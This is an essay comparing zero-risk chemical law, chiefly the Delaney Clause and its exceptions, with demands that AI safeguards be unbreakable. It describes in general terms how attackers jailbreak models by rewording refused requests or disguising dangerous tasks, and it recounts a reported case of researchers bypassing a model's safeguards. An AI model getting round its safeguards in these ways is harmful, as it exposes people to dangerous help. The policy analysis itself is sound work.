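# What zero-risk laws teach about demanding unbreakable AI safeguards

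## Zero-risk rules and AI safeguards: the basic terms

A zero-risk standard is a legal rule that forbids an activity if it carries any risk, however small, of a named harm. The best-known example is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958. It bars any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and is popularly summarized as "no carcinogen in food". A similar rule for artificial intelligence would be "no jailbreak may succeed". A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to give help its developer meant to block.

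The US government has already acted on something close to a zero-risk rule for AI safeguards. On June 12, 2026, it placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the newest models from the AI company Anthropic. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The controls applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30.

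### Six kinds of safety standard

Laws on dangerous substances differ in how much risk they allow and in who has to prove what. When there is little scientific evidence, the second difference can matter more, because the side with the burden of proof loses if nobody knows the answer.

The Delaney Clause sets a standard of zero risk. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Statutory Authority for Regulating Carcinogens* (1987) classes it as a "no-risk" law because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may consider only the risk to health. A manufacturer has to prove an additive safe before selling it. If evidence shows that the additive causes cancer, the wording of the clause allows no exception for tiny doses or large benefits.

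"Reasonable certainty of no harm" is a looser standard. Since 1996, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to apply it before allowing pesticide residue on food. The manufacturer supplies the studies, but EPA officials must make the safety finding themselves, after considering the pesticide's toxicity, the residue on food and other exposure, such as through drinking water. Walker (2001), in *Some Dangers of Taking Precautions Without Adopting the Precautionary Principle*, notes that the FDA's definitions of "safe" for additives use much the same wording.

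A negligible-risk standard sets a numerical limit, usually one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. Walker quotes a House committee that expected EPA to interpret "reasonable certainty" as that same limit for carcinogens, so the phrase and the number can amount to one rule. To show that a substance meets the standard, the regulator calculates its risk from the manufacturer's tests, using assumptions that tend to overstate the danger. If all of the roughly 340 million Americans faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, the expected toll would be 340 cancers over about seventy years, or roughly five a year.

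Technology-based standards don't consider how much risk remains. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency identifies the best treatment technology that an industry can afford and sets numerical limits on factory wastewater based on that technology's performance. A plant may meet the limits by any means. EPA has to establish what the technology achieves, but nobody has to prove at this stage that the river is safe, because other parts of the Clean Water Act cover that. A numerical limit is enforceable only if there is an approved method for measuring the pollutant. This condition is easy to meet for grease in water and much harder to meet for AI safeguards.

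US pesticide registration weighs risk against benefit. EPA may register a product if it poses no "unreasonable risk to man or the environment", and the statutory definition, reproduced in a Purdue University guide to the law, includes economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. An insecticide that does some damage to bees can be registered if the harvest it saves is worth enough. The manufacturer must show that its product meets this standard, a burden that EPA's summary of the *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)* traces to amendments of 1972.

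The British approach is called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The UK Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure workers' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". If a factory owner is prosecuted for leaving a machine unguarded, Section 40 requires the owner to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

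In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration limited benzene, an industrial solvent, to one part per million in workplace air. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. As *Statutory Authority for Regulating Carcinogens* recounts, a plurality of the justices held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that the agency must show that a significant risk is more likely than not. So when the evidence is thin, the burden of proof keeps a new food additive off the market but lets a workplace chemical remain in the air.

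As rules about jailbreaks, the six standards might read as follows.

| Standard | A rule for AI in the same form | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | No release of a model once anyone has found a working jailbreak | The developer proves safety; one working jailbreak settles the matter |
| Reasonable certainty of no harm | Release only if competent experts are reasonably certain that no serious harm will follow | The developer supplies evidence; the regulator makes the finding |
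| Negligible risk | Release only if the chance of a named disaster is below a set figure | The regulator calculates the chance from the developer's tests |
| Technology-based | Safeguards must perform as well as the best affordable ones | The regulator establishes what the best achieve; the developer matches it |
| Risk against benefit | Release if the model's uses outweigh the likely misuse | The developer makes the case |
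| ALARP | Add safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth | The developer, if prosecuted, proves that it could not reasonably have done more |

### What a model safeguard is

A model safeguard is a measure that stops an AI model from giving harmful help, such as assistance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists harmlessness training, refusal techniques and the monitoring of inputs and outputs as general safeguards. Developers usually combine several safeguards.

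The innermost layer is trained refusal, which means the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Filters form the layer around the model. Many are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the user's request and the model's reply and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. When a filter on Fable 5 blocks an exchange, the system passes the request to a less capable model.

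Account monitoring works more slowly. The developer searches past conversations for patterns of misuse, which can expose a user who has split one forbidden task into many innocent-looking ones. Access limits restrict who can use a capability. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, which has the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data. The Frontier Model Forum classifies this approach as capability limitation.

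Stacking safeguards means an attack has to beat every layer. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, one attack in a thousand would get through. The misses are unlikely to be independent, because a determined attacker looks for wording that beats all three layers, so more attacks will probably get through.

Stricter filters block more harmful use, but also more harmless use. A filter has little information beyond the words of a request, and honest and malicious users often type the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, so a filter that blocks every question about growing pathogens will also block theirs.

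Developers respond by also blocking requests that are probably harmless but lie close to dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this band of requests a "safety margin". When Fable 5 came out, the blocked area covered almost all of biology. Anthropic said the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions overall. Because misuse is rare, even a low trigger rate can mean that many harmless requests are blocked for each harmful one. If a million requests include ten harmful ones, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests will produce about 10,000 of these errors, called false refusals, and catch at most ten harmful requests.

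The trade-off between safety and usefulness can improve. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rules that described harmless uses in more detail. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Because better classification of requests has not been enough in those fields, the company proposes trusted access for researchers, which involves checking who they are.

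### Three demands that all sound absolute

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a high-level principle for regulating AI. Someone who wants such a principle to hold without exception could be asking for any of three things.

One meaning of "unbreakable" is that a safeguard never fails. For an AI model, that means nobody can ever jailbreak it, whatever wording they try. A single jailbreak disproves the claim, and testing cannot confirm it because nobody can try every possible input. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. It has an obvious interest in keeping expectations modest, but it also knows its own defences well.

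Another is that a harm never happens, for example that nobody ever builds a weapon with the model's help. This depends on many people whom the developer does not control. An attacker may get past the safeguard and still do no harm, because the jailbreak yields nothing useful or the attacker gives up. Someone may also use an ordinary answer to do something terrible, even though every filter worked as designed.

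A demand that someone never do a named act is easier to obey, because that person controls the act. A company can keep a promise never to release a model before outside testers have examined it, and an inspector can check whether it did. The Delaney Clause is a demand of this kind. Its text, in the US Code's *Food additives* (2013), forbids officials to treat an additive as safe after a finding that it causes cancer, and they can comply fully by refusing approval. The clause does not guarantee that nobody will get cancer from food. Walker notes that US law judges natural ingredients by a much milder test, based on whether the amount present would ordinarily injure health.

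In law, the slogan "No carcinogen in food" means that officials may not grant an approval, although it sounds like a promise about harm. "No jailbreak may succeed," by contrast, is a demand about how a system performs while strangers attack it. Officials could obey the food rule, but that is no evidence that developers could obey the AI one. A closer parallel to Delaney would be a ban on releasing a model once someone has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests.

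### Where chemicals and attackers differ

A food dye affects rats the same way in the hundredth test as in the first, although better instruments may detect smaller traces of it. People attacking an AI safeguard, however, learn from a refusal, reword the request and try again. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The result of a safeguard test therefore depends partly on the testers' skill, and a more skilled group might get a different result next month.

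Developers can also adapt, because unlike the makers of a dye, they can fix their product after someone finds a flaw. Within three weeks of the export controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the technique the Amazon researchers reported, though it caused more false refusals in routine coding work.

The other large difference is dose. Regulators commonly assume that, at low doses, the extra lifetime risk of cancer equals the potency of the substance multiplied by the daily dose, so half the dose carries half the risk. This assumption is a cautious convention, not an established fact about every carcinogen, but it lets regulators calculate a risk and define "negligible".

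The harm from leaked answers does not follow such a line. In the Amazon case, Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. If that is right, the jailbreak succeeded but gave an attacker almost nothing new. However, a single answer that supplied the missing step in making a pathogen could do enormous harm. This weakens the usual case for tolerating a low failure rate, because a regulator who accepts a few leaks in a million cannot be sure that those few will be minor.

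Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would serve some of the purposes of a potency figure. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can get hold of it. The last criterion has no real counterpart in toxicology. One consumer's tumour does not spread to the next, so small individual risks add up in a fairly predictable way. But once someone posts a jailbreak online, everyone who reads it can use it until the developer fixes the flaw, so the previous week's failure rate no longer indicates how often the safeguard will fail.

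Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), argues that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify, and that it can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. A one-in-a-million limit for jailbreaks would raise both problems. Before any testing, someone would have to decide whether to count attempts, leaked answers or injuries, and much of the rule's strictness would depend on that choice.

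## How the Delaney Clause works and why it grew stricter as tests improved

The Delaney Clause bars any additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", without setting a numerical limit. It also bars additives found to cause cancer in other kinds of test, such as injection, if the tests are "appropriate for the evaluation of the safety of food additives".

### How the clause became law

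James Delaney, a congressman from New York, chaired House hearings on chemicals in food in the early 1950s. In 1957 he introduced a bill to bar any additive found to cause cancer. His wife had cancer at the time, according to Samuels's *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause*. His public reason was a 1955 FDA ruling on Aramite, a pesticide that caused cancer in animals. The FDA had allowed residues of up to one part per million on some crops after expert advisers saw no hazard at that level. Delaney said the ruling had opened a door to carcinogens in food, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked".

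The FDA's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, opposed Delaney's clause. Its own bill already required proof that an additive was safe, and officials saw no reason to single out one disease. They also thought his wording went too far. The health secretary, Marion Folsom, pointed out that scientists could give animals cancer by injecting sugar in a certain way, and nobody wanted to ban sugar. This history comes from *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988) by Merrill, a law professor who had been the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s.

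Scientists who testified disagreed about whether a carcinogen could have a safe dose. Maurice Seevers of the University of Michigan said that every substance had one. Francis Ray of the University of Florida accepted that some carcinogens might have one but said that others certainly did not, so he wanted the law to assume, "at least tentatively", that none did. Ray's argument makes sense when nobody can tell the two groups apart, but it gets weaker as scientists learn to distinguish them.

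The House committee left Delaney's ban out of the bill it sent to the floor in July 1958, but his colleagues agreed to add it before the House voted, using narrower wording that the department had supplied. Under that wording, cancer counted if it came from eating the substance, but cancer found in any other kind of test counted only if the test was appropriate. This dealt with the problem of the injected sugar. A Senate report then said the bill meant the same with or without the clause, which Merrill finds hard to believe. A general safety standard lets officials change their minds as the science changes, whereas the clause fixed their answer in advance.

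A year later, shoppers saw what zero tolerance could mean. On November 9, 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the FDA announced that chemists had found aminotriazole, a carcinogenic weedkiller, in that year's cranberries. Sales of fresh cranberries fell by about three-quarters, and shops put up signs to show that the government had tested and cleared their berries.

The cranberry scare fell under a different law from the Delaney Clause, though people often link the two. Congress had excluded pesticide residues on raw crops from the definition of a food additive. They came under a 1954 amendment, which made a raw crop unlawful if it carried any residue outside the limits set for that pesticide (Merrill, 1978, *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*). Growers were supposed to spray the weedkiller aminotriazole only after the harvest, so the berries should have contained none. According to a reader's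 letter on the produce-trade blog Perishable Pundit, the FDA had already confiscated three million pounds of cranberries over the same chemical in 1957, before the clause existed. The letter is weak evidence, but a seizure that early would be consistent with the FDA acting under the 1954 amendment.

By then the department had come to support the clause. In the summer of 1959 it had sent the House a bill on colourings that contained the same ban on carcinogens, and Merrill suggests that the cranberry affair strengthened its support. Arthur Flemming, who had succeeded Folsom, told the House that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. If research ever found a way, he said, the department would ask Congress for the authority to use it. His promise implies that officials could not relax the ban by themselves under the law. Congress extended the clause to colours in 1960.

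### From a rat study to a ban

Researchers typically test a substance by feeding it to rats or mice for about two years, at several doses, and comparing them with animals that received none. The FDA then decides whether the substance induced cancer. If it did, the FDA must refuse to approve the additive, or withdraw approval if it is already on sale.

The doses in these tests are usually far higher than the amounts people eat, because the groups of animals are small. If a substance caused cancer in one rat in a thousand, a group of fifty rats would probably show no cases, so researchers raise the dose to make a weak effect visible. Under the clause, a tumour at the highest dose has the same legal result as a tumour at the lowest.

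The FDA uses scientific judgment when it interprets the test. Officials can reject a study that was badly run or gave the substance by an unsuitable route. They decide whether benign tumours count, and whether a result in one sex of one species is enough. Flemming told Congress in 1960 that one isolated, inexplicable tumour would not be enough.

The FDA also has some discretion in interpreting the word "induce." In the 1970s it allowed the nutrient selenium in animal feed, although some studies suggested that selenium could cause cancer. The FDA reasoned that high doses led to cancer by damaging the liver, so a dose too low to harm the liver would be safe. Such judgments can also favor familiar products. Merrill thinks the FDA was probably more willing to find cancer in tests of new additives than in tests of established ones.

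After a finding that an additive causes cancer, the FDA may not consider how little of it people eat, how useful it is, or whether the same tumours could occur in humans. Federal courts ruled in 1987 and 1992 that the clause does not allow a risk to be excused as trivial. However, the clause does not cover ingredients that the law leaves out of its definition of an additive, and Congress made an exception for some animal drugs.

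An AI rule designed like the Delaney Clause would let experts decide whether a reported jailbreak was real, but not whether it gave an attacker anything new.

### The moving zero

The clause's wording has stayed the same, but it came to cover more substances as chemists detected smaller traces and toxicologists tested more chemicals.

As chemical tests improved, the set of known additives grew. The legal definition includes substances that can reasonably be expected to get into food, for example from packaging. When no instrument can detect such a substance, officials have little reason to expect it. In 1955 chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 50 parts per billion as zero, so in practice "zero" meant too little to detect. If a wrapper left 10 parts per billion of some chemical in cheese, a laboratory in 1955 would probably have found nothing, but by 1979 a good one might have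 measured it.

Merrill collected these detection limits:

| Date | What laboratories could detect |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Pesticide residues down to about 50 parts per billion |
| 1958 | DES, a synthetic hormone given to livestock, down to 100 parts per billion |
| 1966 | Nearly all groups of pesticides, still only down to about 50 parts per billion |
| 1979 | DES down to one part per billion or less, and some other substances in parts per trillion |
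| 1980–82 | Sixty chemicals in an FDA food survey, 39 of them at levels below 50 parts per billion |

The FDA's researchers would probably have missed those 39 chemicals with the methods of 1955. A 1979 health department report estimated that the smallest measurable amounts had shrunk by a factor of up to ten million since 1930. The best records concern pesticides, many of which were regulated under other laws, but the same advances also revealed traces of other chemicals.

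Meanwhile, toxicologists were finding more carcinogens. In 1957 W. C. Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who wanted a ban, could name only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminants as suspects. By 1961 his list had grown to seventeen direct additives and nineteen dyes. Systematic testing began in the 1960s. In 1984 the biochemist Bruce Ames reported that the institute had judged 60% of about 200 chemicals carcinogenic over eight years of testing. Researchers had tended to test chemicals they already suspected, so the share among all chemicals may be much lower. Ames argued that even a share of 10% would be a problem for rules that assumed carcinogens were rare.

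Most additives had still not been thoroughly tested. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 1984 that only 5% of 8,627 food chemicals had enough data for a complete evaluation of their risks, and that 46% had no toxicity information at all. An additive could therefore stay on the market because nobody had studied it, while a better-studied and possibly safer one had to be withdrawn.

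More sensitive chemical tests made the clause stricter mainly for substances present in trace amounts. Colours and sweeteners were already easy to detect in food, so for them animal tests had the greater effect.

A ban on any successful jailbreak would also grow stricter as testers improved. A better instrument does not make a trace of a chemical more dangerous, but a new jailbreak technique can increase the actual risk because attackers can use it too.

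### Cyclamate and saccharin

In October 1969 the health secretary, Robert Finch, moved to take the artificial sweetener cyclamate off the market after rats fed large amounts of a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. The Delaney Clause's formal role in this decision is less clear than popular accounts suggest, though they often treat it as the classic Delaney ban. By Merrill's count, the FDA forbade fourteen food constituents between the early 1950s and 1977 because they caused cancer in laboratory animals. It expressly invoked the clause for only three of them, saccharin and two lesser-known chemicals.

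With cyclamate gone, saccharin was the only non-nutritive sweetener approved for American food. On March 9, 1977, the FDA announced that it would have to ban saccharin because a Canadian government study had confirmed that the sweetener caused cancer in rats. The agency estimated that drinking a can of diet soda a day would raise a person's risk of bladder cancer by between zero and four in 10,000. The upper figure is 400 times the one-in-a-million level that regulators often treat as negligible, so the risk was not clearly trivial.

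The public was still furious. Congressman James Martin objected that the rats had shown a significant increase in bladder cancer only when two generations ate 2.5 grams of saccharin per kilogram of body weight every day. For a 70-kilogram person, that would be 175 grams a day. Another congressman, Andrew Jacobs, proposed keeping saccharin on sale with a warning label reading "The Canadians have determined saccharin is dangerous to your rat's health."

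The FDA had no power to make an exception for a popular product, so in late 1977 Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which barred the agency from acting against saccharin for eighteen months and ordered studies of the sweetener and of food safety law. Congress later renewed the restriction, and saccharin stayed on sale.

### Six flavourings, and styrene

In 2018 the FDA removed seven synthetic flavourings from its list of permitted additives, six of them because of the clause. Environmental and consumer groups had petitioned for the removals and later sued to get an answer. The six were benzophenone, ethyl acrylate, methyl eugenol, myrcene, pulegone and pyridine, and all had caused cancer in rats or mice in government-sponsored studies. The FDA said in *Food Additive Regulations; Synthetic Flavoring Agents and Adjuvants* (2018) that it was reasonably certain all six were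 harmless as people used them, but that the clause required it to withdraw approval.

Some of the animal results had little relevance to people. Ethyl acrylate caused tumours only in the rodent forestomach, an organ humans lack. Most of the six also occur naturally in food in far larger amounts than manufacturers added. By an industry estimate, companies used about 860 kilograms of myrcene a year as a flavouring, while citrus juice and other foods supplied more than 14 million kilograms. The FDA's decision did not affect those natural sources.

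Methyl eugenol is a harder case, because the body can turn it into a substance that binds to DNA. Researchers had found the resulting DNA damage in 150 of 151 samples of human liver, although nearly all the donors had cancer or chronic liver disease. The FDA thought a cancer risk unlikely, partly because people get about 488 times as much methyl eugenol from basil and other natural sources as from the flavouring. But it admitted that the science was not good enough to put a number on the risk. The clause did not require that number, which is useful when nobody can calculate the risk but a drawback when a calculation would show that there is almost none.

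The FDA removed styrene, the seventh flavouring, from the list for a commercial reason. The Styrene Information and Research Center, an industry body, told the agency that companies no longer used it in food and asked for its removal. The FDA agreed in a separate rule, *Food Additives Permitted for Direct Addition to Food for Human Consumption; Styrene* (2018), without reviewing styrene's safety. In the statement *FDA removes 7 carcinogenic flavorings from approved food additives list*, Laura MacCleery of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, one of the petitioners, nevertheless welcomed the removal of "seven such carcinogenic synthetic flavorings". Companies had until October 9, 2020, to replace the other six, according to FDA Law Blog's *Citing Delaney Clause, FDA Revokes Food Additive Approval of Six Artificial Flavoring* (2018).

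### Red No. 3

Red No. 3 is a synthetic dye that gives sweets, frostings and some medicines a cherry-red colour. American officials first approved it in 1907, and in 1969 the FDA listed it permanently for food and oral drugs. Two long feeding studies, published together in 1987, found thyroid tumours in male rats. At the highest dose, the dye made up 4% of the animals' diet.

In 1990 the FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics, such as lipstick and rouge, and in drugs applied to the skin. Its approval for those uses had always been provisional, so the agency could decline to extend it. The permanent listing for food lasted another 35 years. The law sets no deadline for withdrawing an additive after a finding of cancer, as Merrill had pointed out in the 1970s.

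The Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned against the dye in 2022, and California banned it from food in 2023. The FDA revoked its approval in January 2025 in *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), while explaining at length why it did not think the dye was dangerous.

Large amounts of the dye raise the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone in male rats. The hormone makes thyroid tissue grow, which seems to be how the tumours eventually arise. Rodents are much more sensitive to this effect than people are, and studies have not shown that the dye consistently changes people's thyroid hormones. The dye did not cause cancer in female rats, or in mice, gerbils or dogs, and the FDA had no evidence that it caused cancer in humans.

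The agency also estimated the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, whereas rats had shown no relevant thyroid effects at 35.8 milligrams. It described the gap as 210-fold, although the two published figures give a ratio of about 143, which is still a wide margin. The agency concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", but it still had to revoke the approval.

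Several people who commented on the petition asked the FDA to use its scientific judgment, arguing that the dye did not damage DNA and caused tumours only indirectly. The FDA had accepted similar reasoning for selenium in the 1970s, but this time it refused. It agreed that the dye did not damage DNA, but said that nobody had established exactly how it caused tumours and that, in any case, the clause made no distinction between direct and indirect carcinogens. It also turned down a request for an advisory committee, because nobody seriously disputed that the dye caused cancer in male rats.

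The order gives food manufacturers until January 15, 2027, to stop using Red No. 3, and makers of drugs taken by mouth until January 18, 2028. Companies may still sell products they coloured before those dates.

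## How agencies and courts made exceptions for trivial risks

When the FDA banned Red No. 3 in 2025, it treated the ban as mandatory under the Delaney Clause. In the 1980s, it had read the clause as allowing exceptions when the risk to people was tiny, and on that basis approved two dyes that caused cancer in animals. The agency had reached that reading through a series of narrower exceptions beginning in 1973, but a court rejected it in 1987.

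Lawyers call such an exception *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim meaning that the law does not concern itself with trifles. To make one, an agency must calculate the chance of cancer at the doses people actually receive, a method called quantitative risk assessment. Cooper (1985), who had followed Merrill as the FDA's chief counsel, argued in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that each exception made the agency more confident in these calculations and so more willing to make another.

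### "No residue" in meat

Congress made the first exception itself, for DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow and that was known to cause cancer in animals. The FDA had approved some companies' DES products before 1958, and that year's law left those approvals in place. The agency then refused new applicants, so only the companies it had already approved could sell DES. In 1962 Congress ended their advantage by allowing farmers to give livestock a carcinogenic drug if "no residue" of it would "be found" in the meat, milk or eggs by a test method that the FDA had approved.

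The exception therefore depended on how sensitive the chemists' tests were. The FDA at first wanted the best method available, but chemists kept inventing better ones. By 1970 it generally wanted a method that could measure two parts per billion, even though some carcinogens are much more potent than others. Until 1971 chemists could not find DES in beef liver if farmers stopped feeding it to cattle 48 hours before slaughter. Chemists then detected it with a new method, and the FDA lengthened the wait to seven days. Later studies with radioactive DES detected traces 120 days after implantation.

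In 1973 the FDA proposed to start from the risk instead. A manufacturer would use animal tests to calculate the residue that gave a person a one-in-100-million lifetime risk of cancer, and would supply a method able to detect that much. If the method detected nothing, the drug would meet the law's "no residue" condition, although some of it would probably still be there. In 1977 the agency raised the allowed risk to one in a million and said this would not significantly compromise public health.

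Suppose 10 parts per billion of a drug in beef carried a risk of one in 100,000. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the 1977 figure would require a method that could detect 1 part per billion, and the 1973 figure would require one that could detect 0.01 parts per billion.

Both figures were judgments about how much risk people should put up with, not measurements. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute suggested one in 100 million as an example of "virtual safety", while acknowledging that any such definition was arbitrary. Kathryn Kelly looked into the history of the one-in-a-million figure in 1991 and called the idea that it defines acceptable risk a myth. The FDA could make its limit a hundred times looser in four years because no experiment could prove either figure wrong.

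The rule had little immediate success. A court threw out the 1977 version because the FDA had not let the public comment on its changes, and the agency was still publishing revised proposals in 1985, according to Merrill. Despite the exception, the FDA withdrew its approval of DES in 1979 because no available method was sensitive enough. But the agency came to use one in a million as its usual cutoff for trivial risk.

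### Plastic bottles and hair dye

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, set out the general doctrine in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a case about air pollution. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that agencies could usually make exemptions "when the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value". He added that Congress could rule out such exemptions by being "extraordinarily rigid", and that an agency could not make one merely because a rule's costs exceeded its benefits.

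Leventhal applied the idea to food the same year, in *Monsanto v. Kennedy*. Monsanto had designed a plastic soft-drink bottle made with acrylonitrile, a chemical that early test results suggested might cause cancer. Under extreme conditions, traces of it leaked from the first version into the drink. Monsanto redesigned the bottle, and the FDA then found no leakage using a test that could detect 10 parts per billion. Donald Kennedy, the FDA commissioner, banned the new bottle anyway, because a calculation based on the original bottle predicted that a few molecules would still get through. The law covers anything that "may reasonably be expected" to become part of food, and Kennedy thought the prediction was enough to meet that standard.

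The court sent the decision back to the FDA commissioner. It held that he could disregard leakage so slight that it clearly raised no health concern, though it gave no figure. If he did, acrylonitrile would not count as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause would not apply. Merrill warns against reading too much into the case. The FDA had not formally found that acrylonitrile caused cancer, and the definition of an additive is vague enough to need interpreting, whereas Congress wrote the Delaney Clause to remove discretion.

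The Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision concerned workplaces, but the plurality's statement that "safe" does not mean free of risk helped any agency that wanted to ignore small risks. The plurality considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but said a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be significant. The FDA's figure of one in a million is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, so the examples neither support nor contradict it.

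Also in 1980, the FDA approved lead acetate, the colouring in the hair dye Grecian Formula. Lead causes cancer in rodents that eat it, but for colours that people do not swallow, the clause applies only if the animal test was "appropriate" for judging that kind of use. The manufacturer's study found that about half a microgram of lead passed through the scalp at each application, compared with at least 35 micrograms already in a normal person's blood. The FDA estimated the cancer risk at well below one in a million and ruled that the feeding studies were not appropriate for judging the dye.

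The FDA seems to have worked backwards, judging the test unsuitable because the calculated risk was small. Merrill found that the agency's reasoning was more assertion than analysis.

### Impurities in dyes

Every manufactured chemical contains impurities, and better instruments kept detecting carcinogens among them. Until the late 1970s the FDA generally refused any additive that contained a carcinogen. It made exceptions for lead and arsenic because they contaminate practically everything.

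In 1982 the agency announced that it would apply the Delaney Clause only to an additive as a whole. If the additive passed its animal tests, officials would judge any cancer-causing impurity in it separately, under the ordinary safety standard. On the same day they approved Green No. 6, a drug and cosmetic dye that contained p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals. They estimated the cancer risk from the p-toluidine at between one in 15 million and one in 150 million.

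Glenn Scott, a private citizen, challenged the FDA's approval of a related dye, Green No. 5, which contained less of the same impurity. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the FDA in *Scott v. FDA* (1984) because the law banned additives that induce cancer, and nobody had found that the dye itself did.

The argument fits the law's wording but is scientifically awkward. If an impurity causes cancer, a dye containing it presumably does too, but too rarely to show up in a test on a few hundred rats. The impurity in Green No. 6, p-toluidine, made up about 0.04% of the dye, so animals that ate the dye got very little of it, which may be the main reason the dye passed its test.

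A ban on AI models with working jailbreaks would lead to a similar argument over whether a flaw was in the model or only in one of the filters around it.

### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

Lead acetate was itself a carcinogen, but the FDA had called it an unusual case and set aside the animal tests. The agency had not yet approved a colour after accepting tests showing that the colour caused cancer. In the early 1980s the FDA concluded that six colours caused cancer in animals. Its food safety centre and its commissioner recommended banning them, but their superiors at the health department refused. Cooper thought the evidence was "overwhelming" that Secretary Margaret Heckler or her immediate staff had overruled the centre.

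Officials considered a compromise that would have kept the clause partly in effect by ignoring only risks below one in 100 million and banning anything riskier. They rejected it, perhaps because the dyes might still have been banned. In August 1986 the FDA approved two of the dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin, and said it would treat any lifetime risk below one in a million the same way.

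A panel of government scientists had estimated the cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. If all 340 million Americans used both dyes throughout their lives, these estimates would mean about one cancer every 3,900 years from Orange No. 17 and one every two years from Red No. 19. Both are worst-case estimates and far fewer people used the dyes, so the actual number of cancers was probably much lower.

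The consumer group Public Citizen sued, challenging the FDA's power to act on the estimates but not the estimates themselves. Shortly before the government had to file its brief, the FDA changed its explanation, reportedly because the Justice Department insisted. The FDA now said that although the dyes had caused cancer in laboratory animals, they did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, because the risk at ordinary doses was negligible.

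Merrill guesses that the department was trying not to contradict itself. Nitrite protects meat from botulism, so in 1979 officials had wanted to phase it out gradually if tests showed that it caused cancer. Attorney General Griffin Bell told them that they alone could decide whether it was a carcinogen, but that Congress would then have to decide whether people could go on using it. By arguing about the meaning of "induce", the department avoided contradicting that advice.

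In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected both explanations "with some reluctance". The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut every 250 days would be riskier, if the peanut contained as much of a natural mould toxin as the FDA allowed. But the colour law required officials to weigh exposure and other factors only for dangers other than cancer. It plainly barred them from approving any colour that induces cancer in animals.

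The history of the law supported the same conclusion. In 1960 some scientists asked Congress to let the FDA allow minute amounts of a carcinogen if experts thought them probably harmless, and the House committee refused because this would weaken the clause. Congress also knew that researchers gave animals high doses, so the FDA could not use its new reading of "induce" to discount a positive result just because people received smaller doses.

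The government's best reply was that the committee's refusal in 1960 concerned a different question, whether a carcinogen had a threshold dose below which it had no effect. The FDA was now relying on calculations of a real but negligible risk. The judges thought this made its case weaker. If Congress would not let officials approve a dose they believed carried no risk, it could hardly have meant to let them approve one that carried a small risk. That logic seems right to me, though it does not make the result sensible.

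The ruling's argument about the purpose of the law is weaker. The judges admitted that a strict reading could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a poisonous but non-carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 10 million, which the ordinary safety standard would allow. The judges found no sign that anyone had pointed this out to Congress. But their numbers were hypothetical, and they did not identify a real case in which such a switch had increased the danger.

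The decision also left the law treating similar risks very differently, as these official estimates show.

| Substance | Highest estimate of lifetime cancer risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | The court overturned its approval |
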